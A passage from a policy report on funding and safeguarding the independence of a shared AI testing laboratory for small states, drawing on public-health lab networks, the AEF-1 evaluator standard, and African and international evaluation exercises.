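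The network survived and had more than 770 laboratories in April 2026, according to Vetter's *Disease Prevention Relies on a Strong Surveillance System*. The Foundation was still raising money for them. But in 2025, scientists at Uganda's reference laboratory reported shortages of staff, chemicals and test kits in the network, according to WHO Foundation's *What Does it Take to Track and Tame Measles Outbreaks?*. That laboratory trains staff, checks quality and identifies measles strains for eight other countries. Measles & Rubella Partnership's *Measles Cases Surge as Immunization Coverage Stalls and Funding Falls* also describes the laboratory networks as "strained".

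Gavi's *Measles is making a comeback in some countries* puts measles deaths in 2025 at about 72,000, the lowest number in any year since 2000, although a WHO director had predicted many more deaths early that year. The low number is weak evidence of what a collapse of the laboratory network would have done, because the network never collapsed and vaccination affects deaths far more directly than laboratory tests do. The estimate is also based partly on countries' own reports of disease, which become less reliable when laboratories run out of test kits.

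*The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks*, the report of a workshop held in August 2025, cites an unpublished survey of 30 African countries. More than half relied on donors for core laboratory work, and half could not have kept services going for more than three months without outside support.

### Other ways to fund laboratories

| Laboratories | Who pays | Amount | Main weakness |
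|---|---|---|---|
| Measles and rubella network | One government, until 2025 | About $8 million a year | One decision ends the funding |
| Caribbean Public Health Agency | Member governments, through quotas, and donors | Differs by member | Members pay late |
| US clinical laboratory programme | The laboratories it regulates | $248 every two years for the simplest certificate in 2025 | Needs a great many laboratories |
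| WHO's influenza network | Manufacturers that use it, alongside governments | $28 million a year from manufacturers | Depends on companies needing the network |
| EU reference laboratories for food and animal health | The EU budget | Up to all of their approved costs | Needs a large common budget |

Quotas give every member a reason to care how the laboratory spends its money, but some members of Caribbean regional bodies, including the health agency, have fallen behind on their payments. Late payment does harm even if the money eventually arrives. If twelve members each owe $500,000 and three pay a year late, the laboratory is short of $1.5 million, a quarter of its income, and may have to lay off specialists it cannot easily rehire. It needs a reserve at least as large as that shortfall. The members could also agree that a government two years behind loses its vote on priorities but can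 still send urgent cases.

The American clinical programme can charge low fees because it regulates more than 300,000 laboratories. Fee income can be hard to spend, though. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that the programme had a surplus of tens of millions of dollars but couldn't hire enough staff, because federal hiring limits applied to it too.

The levy on influenza companies came from the agreement that settled the dispute over virus samples. It was meant to cover half the network's running costs, or about $28 million of the $56.5 million WHO had estimated for 2010. Each company's share depends on its sales of influenza products. Most of the money goes to preparedness, including laboratories in poorer countries, so companies pay for capacity in places where they may sell little. The amount needs to rise with prices, since $28 million bought about a third less in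 the United States in 2025 than in 2010.

The EU's grants are the most secure of these, partly because the EU sets its overall budget for seven years at a time. The EU can also replace a laboratory without losing the funding. When Britain left the EU, its laboratories could no longer serve as EU reference laboratories, so the European Commission gave their work on bird flu to an Italian institute and their work on foot-and-mouth disease to French and Belgian ones. Scientists still had to transfer materials and expertise, but the Commission did not have to find a new donor. A group of small states outside the EU has no common budget of this kind.

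### What AI testing costs

Published budgets for AI institutes differ in what they cover, and some are a few years old:

| Country | Announced funding |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, as the institute described it in 2025 |
| United States | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre in 2022, which later became the country's institute |
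| Kenya | No comparable public figure |

The British institute's annual budget is more than ten times the grant that kept the measles network running. The Canadian figure, which averages about US$7 million a year, is a better guide for a group of small states, though even that covers research as well as testing.

The computing cost of a single evaluation can be tiny. The Ugandan group Sunbird AI used 20 hours of processor time, which would cost about $60 at a rental price of $3 an hour. But costs are higher for some models. In April 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis said it had spent $2,767 to run seven standard tests on OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It had spent $109 to test GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers directly.

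Agents cost more to test because they work for hours and use many tools. In PaperBench, an OpenAI test from 2025, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. Running o1 once on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, and automated scoring added about $1,300. Later that year, a team led by Princeton researchers reported spending about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. That paid for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine tests, or less than $2 a run.

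People usually cost more than computers. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on each of 1,000 answers from the triage assistant, the work takes 100 hours and costs $5,000 at $50 an hour. Apollo Research's project inside OpenAI took 24 person-months, which would cost $360,000 in salaries at a hypothetical $15,000 a month per specialist. Small states could afford many evaluations like the clinicians' each year, but few like Apollo's.

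Test questions are a recurring expense, and Esposito and Zhang explain why private companies will spend too little on them. A company that makes a valid test can collect only a share, α, of the test's value to society, V. Society benefits from more spending until the last dollar adds only one dollar to V, but the company stops sooner, when the last dollar adds only one dollar to αV. If V grows with the square root of spending, for example, the company spends α² times the ideal amount, so a company that collects half the value spends a quarter of what it should.

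This is a good reason to pay for test questions out of the laboratory's fixed budget. If the laboratory had to recover their cost from each assessment, it would be tempted to keep using old questions. Its budget will also have to rise with the cost of writing harder questions.

### Twelve states and one laboratory

All the figures in this example are invented. Twelve small states share a laboratory, and each needs five assessments a year, 60 in total. The fixed costs, which cover permanent staff, security, test material and legal work, are $6 million a year. Each assessment adds $50,000. The average cost per assessment is

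$6,000,000 / 60 + $50,000 = $150,000

A state that spent $3 million a year on its own smaller laboratory and ran five assessments, each costing another $50,000, would pay $650,000 per assessment. For the island of 300,000 people, that comes to $10.83 per inhabitant a year. An equal share of the common laboratory would cost the island $750,000 a year, or $2.50 per inhabitant.

The states may not split the bill equally, though. Suppose the richest member pays 60% of the fixed costs, and then leaves:

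| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs paid by the other eleven | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| Average fixed bill for each of the eleven | $218,000 | $545,000 |
| Average total bill for each, with five assessments | $468,000 | $795,000 |
| Average cost per assessment across the laboratory | $150,000 | $159,000 |

The average cost of an assessment rises by only 6%, but the eleven remaining states now pay 2.5 times as much toward the laboratory's fixed costs. In general, when a member that pays a share s of the fixed costs leaves, the amount the others pay toward those costs is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). If the departing member paid 25%, the others pay 1.33 times as much.

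The rich member also had a financial reason to leave. It was paying $3.6 million towards the fixed costs, while its own laboratory would have cost $3 million. It might have stayed to gain influence or help its neighbours, but a new government could easily decide that these reasons didn't justify the extra money. Capping each member's share would reduce both the temptation to leave and the damage if a member left. In this example, any share above 50% makes leaving cheaper than staying.

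Other departures could follow. If three of the eleven cannot pay more than $500,000 each towards the fixed costs, they leave, and the remaining eight owe $750,000 each. If two of those cannot afford that, the last six states owe $1 million each. That is still far less than each would pay for its own laboratory, but a finance minister may compare the bill with last year's, or with doing no testing at all.

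A clause requiring two years' notice and continued payment would bring in $7.2 million from the departing rich member, giving the others time to find a replacement or cut costs. But the member might not honour the clause. The United States left WHO in January 2026 with dues unpaid, and a group of small states would have even less power to collect. Collecting contributions in advance is safer. The founding agreement could require every member to deposit one year's contribution when it joins, and let the laboratory keep the deposit if the member leaves without notice.

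An endowment would remove the problem, but at a 4% annual return it would take $150 million to produce $6 million a year, and few donors would give that much.

### A fund that developers pay into

So far the governments have paid for everything. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay instead, through a compulsory pooled fund, to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. They compare this current practice with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

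Under their proposal, a law would require companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale and adjusted for the amount of testing. One public or private body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and assign an evaluator to each case. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan. The administrator would first check their methods, security and staff, then compare prices only among the bids that passed. If several were suitable, it could rotate the work among them. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not choose the replacement.

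The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and delivery of the final assessment. It would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Kalkar and colleagues would also withhold the findings from the administrator.

The fund would have five accounts: ordinary evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and training, public reports, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeating tests, investigating incidents and retesting products, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work. Without the reserve, a laboratory that doubted a result late in the budget year might have no money left to check it.

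The reserve has to be larger than the average need. If each of the 60 assessments in the example has a 10% chance of needing a retest, independently of the others, the laboratory would average six retests a year, costing $300,000. But a reserve of $300,000 would be too small in about 39% of years, compared with about 3% for a reserve of $500,000, which covers ten retests. A fault in a model that many products share could require dozens of retests at once, so the laboratory should also be able to borrow or ask members for more.

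Industry pays for its own scrutiny under several schemes. American drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews through fees since 1992. Companies publicly traded in the United States, along with brokers and dealers, fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. Both systems rest on laws that a legislature can change. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and hand its duties to another agency, but the Senate did not adopt the proposal.

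Voluntary schemes give less protection. Meta set up a trust to fund the independent board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, initially with $130 million for six years. The board's contracts are with the trust, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it still relies entirely on Meta for more money. An AI laboratory funded by a single developer would be in the same position as the measles network, with the added problem of testing its funder's products.

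### Who could make a developer pay

A compulsory fund needs a government that developers cannot ignore, most obviously the United States or the European Union. The EU already charges very large online platforms an annual supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions against Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error. Since even the EU made this mistake, a small state will need very good lawyers for its first levy on a global company.

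Malta could benefit from an EU fund without collecting any money itself. Small states elsewhere would have to negotiate a share of somebody else's fund, perhaps through the account for shared methods and training. An American or European fund could reasonably pay for test cases in languages with few speakers, because a model sold worldwide needs testing in those languages too. But American and European legislators would probably give priority to their own voters.

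The island could tax AI products itself, but this would raise too little. To raise the whole $9 million from a 3% levy on their AI purchases, the twelve governments would have to spend $300 million a year. That is $25 million each, which for the island is $83 per inhabitant. A higher rate would drive some sellers away, and others would add it to their prices.

A fee for each assessment is more realistic. The twelve states could each pay $500,000 to cover the $6 million in fixed costs, and charge the triage company $50,000 to test its product. If the company's contract with the island brings in $150,000 a year and a fifth of that is profit, the fee would take 20 months of profit, and the company might not bid. If the same assessment helps it sell to all twelve states on similar terms, it can expect $360,000 a year in profit, and the fee becomes an ordinary business expense.

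This arrangement would favour large companies. A local start-up that sells an assistant in the national language could not spread its fee over twelve countries, although its product may be the one patients understand best. The fee should depend on the company's revenue, and the common budget should cover the difference. The states should also charge for retests after updates, because otherwise a developer could pay once, change its model every month and leave the ministries with most of the cost.

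The Eastern Caribbean states' joint purchasing service for medicines has covered its running costs with a surcharge on members' purchases, at one time 13%. An AI tender could fund testing in a similar way. Every shortlisted company would pay the testing fee into an account at a regional development bank before the tests start, so it couldn't withhold payment if it disliked the result. A committee would assign the tester.

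None of this applies to the developer of a general chatbot, because the developer is not bidding for a tender on the island. The twelve states could still test the chatbot through its public interface and pay for the work themselves. If a basic assessment cost $50,000, each state's share would be about $4,200.

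## Keeping the laboratory independent

A shared laboratory needs protection against pressure from developers, its host state and stronger laboratories, and a rule against developer pressure does little about the other two. A triage company that has paid its testing fee in advance can't take the money back when it dislikes the result, but it can offer one of the testers a job or refuse to let the laboratory test its next product. The host state may want a domestic company to do well. If a richer country's institute runs a joint test on its own computers, its staff may decide what counts as a failure even when the test is in a language they don't speak.

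### A drug company's veto

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a widely prescribed thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. By the end of 1990 her team had found the products interchangeable for most patients. The contract forbade publication without the company's written consent, and the company invoked that clause. In January 1995 Dong withdrew an article that the medical journal JAMA was about to print, because the university would not defend her against a lawsuit. JAMA published it in April 1997. Dong's team estimated that switching to the cheaper drugs would save Americans $356 million a year.

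A veto can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose testers write ten reports on a developer's products, four of them unfavourable, and the developer blocks three of the four. The public sees seven reports, one of them unfavourable, so the share of unfavourable reports appears to be 14% when it is 40%. Anthropic had a veto over one METR review in October 2026, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing. But a reader who knows only the published reviews cannot tell whether a developer has blocked others. The shared laboratory's contract should give the triage company, say, 20 working days to point out errors and trade secrets before the laboratory publishes.

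Stiftung Warentest, a consumer testing foundation that the German government set up in 1964, needs less cooperation from manufacturers because it buys products anonymously in ordinary shops. In 1975 a maker of ski bindings lost a case against it in Germany's highest civil court, which gave testers wide discretion as long as they are neutral, competent and honest. But in 2014 the chocolate maker Ritter Sport won an injunction after the foundation wrongly accused it of mislabelling an artificial flavouring as natural. A shared AI laboratory could also test public chatbots through anonymous accounts, but it would need the triage company's help to get a test copy of the complete product.

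Developers also decide whom to invite. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected, and proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they hope for more work from the same company or become close to its staff.

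### The conditions in AEF-1

On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It combines a standard with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Evaluators fill in the checklist for one evaluation at a time, so readers can see which conditions that evaluation met.

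The table lists the main conditions and shows how each applies to the triage assistant. The wording on control and conflicts comes from the standard, and the other conditions follow the summary by Adan and colleagues.

| Condition | What AEF-1 requires | In a test of the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The triage company has no seat on the laboratory's board |
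| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator discloses them, including shares and simultaneous jobs | The report mentions a tester's second job at the company |
| Access | At least open-ended questions to the model, ideally its internal workings too | Testers write their own questions |
| Computing power | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | Testers can follow up one odd answer with 500 variations |
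| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | The company can't deliver the product two days before the report is due |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | The company can't remove the chest-pain cases |
| Transparency | The evaluator explains its methods | Readers learn who scored the answers and how |

The conditions depend on each other. A laboratory can do little with full freedom to choose its methods if it has only two days for testing. Even with six months and deep access, it may produce a worthless report if the company decides which results to include.

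Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the rules on control and conflicts. The checklist has a question about staff who simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

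In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman takes this from METR's own published disclosures, but a less open organization could have kept the talks quiet and still completed the checklist correctly. Another researcher had recently left OpenAI before contributing to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI and three other companies. According to Bak-Coleman, the former job does not appear in that report's checklist.

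The condition on control covers only the developer under test, so a rival of the triage company could control the laboratory without breaching the condition, although the laboratory would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. The public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's treatment of relatives and of donors with stakes in AI companies. The checklist has no question that would reveal whether an evaluator had given shares to a sister.

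The organisations that drafted AEF-1 also have an interest in how strict it is. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum and now assesses OpenAI. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces further links between the Forum's members, AI companies and a small group of charitable funders. Shared funders and career moves are good reasons to have outsiders review the standard, though they don't prove that anyone softened a finding.

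*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, demands that evaluators working inside a company have full editorial control and no other significant business with it, and that their payment never depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to bring in several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

A shared laboratory could use AEF-1 as a minimum and add a short rule of its own. Staff would declare any work for a developer or its competitors in the past four years, any job talks, and any shares held by close relatives. The laboratory would also publish its donors' stakes in AI companies. Excluding everyone with past ties might leave it without specialists, since so many have worked for developers. American heart associations use a workable compromise when they write treatment guidelines. An expert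 with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former employee of the triage company could explain how the product works but not score its answers. A tester who began job talks partway through a case would leave it, and a colleague would rescore a sample of the tester's work.

AEF-1 cannot do much about future access. A developer might meet every condition in March and refuse the next test in September because the March report was unfavorable. Adan and colleagues examined the schemes through which companies give researchers free computing power or use of their models, and found none that renews automatically. They also found no published rules on what researchers in the commercial schemes may publish. A tester who relies on such a scheme could become cautious even without being threatened.

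### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues studied who can evaluate AI on their own terms. They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and resolved their disagreements.

Their coding separated design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, which answers count as harmful, and how to score and analyse them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models. They then judged how far the African participants could choose a test, run and repeat it, publish the results and continue afterwards without anyone else's approval.

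| Project | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, on opinions in tweets | African teams | African teams | High |
| Lelapa AI's language model InkubaLM | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, tests in African languages | African teams | Others | Partial |
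| Kenya's part in the joint exercise on agents | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Kenya's part in the joint exercise on languages | Others | Others | None documented |
| Georgia Tech's test of medical models; Barcelona's ultrasound study | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Qhala's critique of HealthBench; a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | African-led teams | They ran no models | Over their own analysis only |

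SAfriSenti shows that independence does not have to be expensive. Researchers at South African universities collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested models on university computers and paid cloud services. They had no specific funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets, which limited how far they could expand.

Uhura had much less protection from developers. An African research community designed the project and translated existing English tests into six languages, but OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and could see only the questions it sent and the answers it received. Nothing suggests that OpenAI influenced the results, but the company could have ended the work by withdrawing access.

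No team that controlled only test design had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends partly on their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team that couldn't run its test could not have received the top rating, however good the design.

Sunbird paid for its computing power with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. Adan and colleagues counted such grants as under the team's control, because the funder could not withdraw them during the project, but counted free credits from a cloud company as only partly under its control. That is reasonable for one study, but if a laboratory has to retest a triage assistant every year, a foundation can end the work by not renewing its grant, just as a company can by withdrawing its credits.

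### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

To see whether these patterns came from poverty or from the way countries share the work, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of the International Network's ten members in its three joint testing exercises. They compiled one record for each member in each exercise, for a total of 29 because the United States did not take part in the third. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so seven records contain no documented role, and the table counts the other 22.

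| Member | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led all or part | Exercises with a documented role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom, each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan and the United States, each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| European Union | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

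Members led all or part of an exercise in eight of the 22 cases, and in all eight the leader also ran models. Members ran models in only five of the other 14 cases.

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the second, Kenyan researchers checked responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them. Kenya was one of only two non-leading members to contribute new tasks. Four non-leading members made substantial contributions to the design of that exercise, and Kenya is the only one of them with no record of running a model. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own rules.

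Canada's record is similar. Its staff translated and checked material in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for those languages and helped analyse the hacking tests, but no document shows them running a model. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money can't explain its role.

These records come from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Kenya may have run a model even if a report does not mention it. The documents also cannot show whether Canada or Kenya chose to specialise. The twelve projects are those that left enough public evidence to study, so they may not be typical of African work. Two of them are Kenya's parts in the joint exercises, so the international findings partly repeat the African ones. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, who could explain how they agreed on the roles.

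### When a division of labour is acceptable

An organiser of the exercises could reply that a network exists to divide the work. Algeria isolates polioviruses and sends them to France for sequencing, but that doesn't mean France is exploiting the Algerian laboratory. Singapore had a working test platform, while Kenya had people who speak Kiswahili and know how fraudsters in Nairobi operate. If every member had built its own platform, the exercise would have cost more and the results would have been harder to compare.

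This reply is right about efficiency, but it assumes that the stronger laboratory makes no mistakes the others need to catch. In the exercise on agents, the automated scoring was especially unreliable in Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice its errors had the least control over it. A division of labour is acceptable if the other laboratories have the right to use the model directly, publish separately and keep the tools afterwards.

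Direct access would let Kenya's institute repeat a suspicious result without asking Singapore. Agent tests elsewhere have cost $2 a run. At that rate, running all ten Kenyan tasks ten times on two models would cost about $400, plus staff time, so an organiser could give every participant an account and a small budget. Larger tests need more than that. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years but, as far as the public record shows, no computing power of its own.

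Separate publication protects a member that disagrees. National measurement institutes have long worked this way when they compare standards, such as those for the kilogram. One institute organises the comparison and drafts the report, but each participant makes its own measurements, and the report lists every result under that participant's name. If Kenya's reviewers think the scoring model accepted a successful fraud, they should likewise be able to publish their own score, even if the leader rejects it. Kenyan staff co-authored the reports on both exercises, but a joint text may have to use wording that everyone accepts.

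Reuse means members keep the tasks, data and software they helped to build and can apply them to the next model. Otherwise, they depend on being invited again to test it. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, thousands of blood samples left West Africa for foreign laboratories, and some researchers in the region later struggled to find out where the samples were or to use them. AI tasks are easier to share because copying a file leaves the original in place.

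More copies also make a leak more likely. If each of ten institutes had a 2% chance of leaking a secret test in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The leader could withhold some questions from members and give each member full rights over the tasks in its own language. Members could still check the withheld questions by asking a third institute to rerun a random sample.

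Adan and colleagues want more than these three rights. They would have each participant lead the work, including the scoring, on at least one type of harm, and would put the length and renewal of access in writing. Kenya's institute could probably lead such work, but two employees in an island ministry could not. The ministry should at least be able to overrule the participant leading the work on whether an answer in the national language is dangerous, because it has the nurses who can judge that.

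### The host state's interests

In late 1986, scientists at the British agriculture ministry's veterinary laboratory identified a new brain disease in cattle, later known as BSE or mad cow disease. The ministry was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farmers. A public inquiry reported in 2000 that the laboratory had restricted information about the disease during the first half of 1987, partly out of concern about exports and political effects. The first scientific description appeared in October 1987. Importing countries had little chance of learning about the disease sooner, because the laboratory that understood it belonged to the government that stood to lose the most from disclosure.

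After the BSE crisis, several governments separated scientific assessment from policy. Britain opened the Food Standards Agency in 2000 and allowed it to publish its advice to ministers. In 2002 Germany created the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which has its own laboratories, and gave risk management to another office. The ministry may not dictate the institute's scientific assessments. These arrangements protect only against political pressure. In 2019 a study for members of the European Parliament found that the German institute had copied long passages from the manufacturers' application into its report on the weedkiller glyphosate. The institute defended this as normal practice.

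Most public AI institutes are closer to the old British model, because they work inside ministries or agencies with wider goals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. NIST says that one of CAISI's aims in the International Network is to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". It also says that the Network's February 2026 consensus reflects much of CAISI's work.

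Every member presumably wants its own methods to become the common ones, and the United States is unusually open about this. A method can be good for everyone even if its developers also wanted to help their own industry. But a small jurisdiction that receives CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model should know that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American technology. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as evidence of American dominance.

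The testers may have been entirely correct, and any well-equipped laboratory could repeat much of their work because DeepSeek had published the models' weights. Readers would also benefit from knowing who asked for the test and why. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to state why they developed an evaluation and which opportunities or risks it covers. A shared laboratory should also name the government that requested the test.

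A host can also change what its laboratory studies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government may set its own priorities, but if the island had relied on that institute to check whether the triage assistant rates women's chest pain as less urgent than men's, it would have had no vote on the change and would have needed a new tester.

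The most drastic step is to order the laboratory to stop. WHO's networks relied on American laboratories as well as American money. In January 2025, days after the order for the United States to leave WHO, CDC's leaders told staff to stop working with the organisation immediately. The break was not complete, as CDC scientists joined WHO's meeting on influenza vaccines by video the next month. The instruction did not change CDC's skills or equipment, so its partners could not have predicted the break from accreditation or good proficiency scores.

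### One host, an international body or rotation

| | One state | International body | Several states in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Short, if the state already has an institute | Often years, because governments must negotiate | Fairly short, but each new host has to prepare |
| Who can stop the work | The host government | Member governments acting together, or a large funder | The current host, until its term ends |
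| Effect on staff | Stable jobs | Stable jobs, with recruitment from many countries | Some leave at every move |
| Main danger | The host's interests shape the priorities | Powerful members dominate, or nobody can agree | Skills and records get lost |

A single host is the practical choice for a first project. The island could ask Singapore's institute to test the assistant next month, whereas a treaty might take years. The contract should let the island publish the results, choose another institute for a second opinion and keep all the transcripts.

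The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, is an example of a laboratory maintained by an international body. Seventeen countries founded it by treaty in 1875. An agreement with France protects its premises. A committee of 18 people, no two of the same nationality, supervises its work, so France can have only one member even though it hosts the laboratory.

An international body can still come under pressure from a powerful member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is based in the Netherlands, but in 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of its budget, campaigned to remove its director-general, José Bustani. The member states voted to dismiss him that April, and an international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful. The organisation does have a good safeguard for its testing. It normally splits samples from a suspected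 chemical attack between at least two approved laboratories in different countries, so that no single government's scientists decide the result.

If twelve small states shared an AI laboratory, their founding agreement could give each member one vote and require nine votes to dismiss the director. The host government would then need eight other members' votes to dismiss a director over a report it disliked. The agreement should also forbid staff to take instructions from any government about a result, as WHO's constitution does for its staff.

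Rotating the laboratory among states prevents any one of them from keeping control, but moving it wastes time. If each move interrupted work for six months, a laboratory that moved every three years would lose a sixth of its time, and one that moved every ten years would lose a twentieth. It makes more sense to keep the specialists where they are and rotate who leads each joint exercise, as measurement institutes do. Kenya might lead a test on fraud and Canada one on privacy, while Singapore lends its platform to both.

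The members should also keep a second site in another country, with copies of the test material and transcripts and a few staff who can run the most urgent tests. Suppose each host country had a 5% chance per year of blocking the work. With one site, the chance of at least one interruption in ten years would be 40%. With two sites, if the hosts acted independently, the chance that both blocked the work in the same year at least once in the decade would be 2.5%.

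That estimate is too optimistic if both sites rent their computers from the same American cloud company, because a single order from the US government could stop both. The laboratory should keep its transcripts, private test cases and downloaded models on computers that its members own.

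## What a government can do with someone else's result

Suppose the shared laboratory tests the triage assistant and concludes it is safe enough for patients. The island's ministry can use that conclusion in two ways. Recognition means the ministry treats the result as its own, so the assistant can go into use without further review. Reliance means the ministry gives the result weight, looks at other evidence and makes its own decision. Medicines regulators do both, because few countries can review every new drug from the beginning.

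The EU practises recognition for many new medicines through central authorisations that bind every member state. *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with the opinions of the new African agency, which each government may follow or ignore. A small state can also adopt recognition on its own. PAHO's *Toolkit for the Establishment of a Medical Products Regulatory System* (2025) suggests that Caribbean countries could treat any medicine with a positive regional recommendation as authorised.

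A government that relies on another body's work remains accountable for its own decision, according to the WHO definition used in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020). If an AI assistant misses heart attacks, the minister cannot avoid responsibility by telling parliament that the laboratory approved it.

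Larger countries also rely on foreign regulators. South Africa's regulator cleared an inherited backlog of 16,000 applications partly by using the work of regulators it trusted, according to Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority*. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* (2021) found that 13 of 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean recognised foreign approvals or used them to shorten their own reviews. The other seven, including those of Brazil, Chile and Cuba, did neither, although Caribbean states rely on approvals from all three.

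### How Caribbean states share medicine reviews

The Caribbean Regulatory System, a small unit inside the regional health agency CARPHA, reviews medicines for the 15 members of the Caribbean Community. Liberti and colleagues describe the steps of its review.

Companies decide whether to apply. Since November 2019, manufacturers have paid $300 per medicine and local importers $150. The medicine must already have approval from a body on the system's list, such as the American FDA, the European Medicines Agency or WHO's approval programme. Staff check that the Caribbean product has the same formula, packaging and factory as the approved one. They then review selected parts of the file, including those on the medicine's stability in hot, humid conditions. They aim to finish within 90 days, and the company has 14 days to answer their questions. After a positive recommendation, each government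 should accept or reject the medicine within 60 days.

| Median time in days | 2017 (10 products) | 2018 (11 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the review to start | 14.5 | 48 |
| Scientific review | 37 | 66 |
| Whole process | 57.5 | 148 |

The process slowed mainly because the unit's only full-time technical officer left, and the post was vacant from December 2017 until March 2018. A part-time officer did the work in the meantime. The unit also began to receive more medicines that needed a new kind of check. Waiting and review times fell back to their 2017 levels in the second half of 2018. A shared AI laboratory with only one specialist in medical AI would have the same weakness.

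In June 2025 the unit still had only three staff, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). It had recommended 353 products since 2017, of which Guyana had registered 164 (46%), Haiti five and the Bahamas two. The Voice gives these three countries as examples, so the regional total is unclear. An earlier study, *Pharmaceutical procurement among public sector procurers in CARICOM*, found that few national governments had bought the recommended products when the list had just passed 100.

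Registration numbers can be low even when governments accept the advice, because the manufacturer still has to follow each country's own procedure and may not bother for a market of 400,000 people. Some Caribbean states had no law requiring medicines to be registered. A government can also use a recommendation without registering anything. The Bahamas' chief pharmacist told The Voice that the system's advice had been instrumental in choosing among COVID-19 vaccines from many donors and suppliers.

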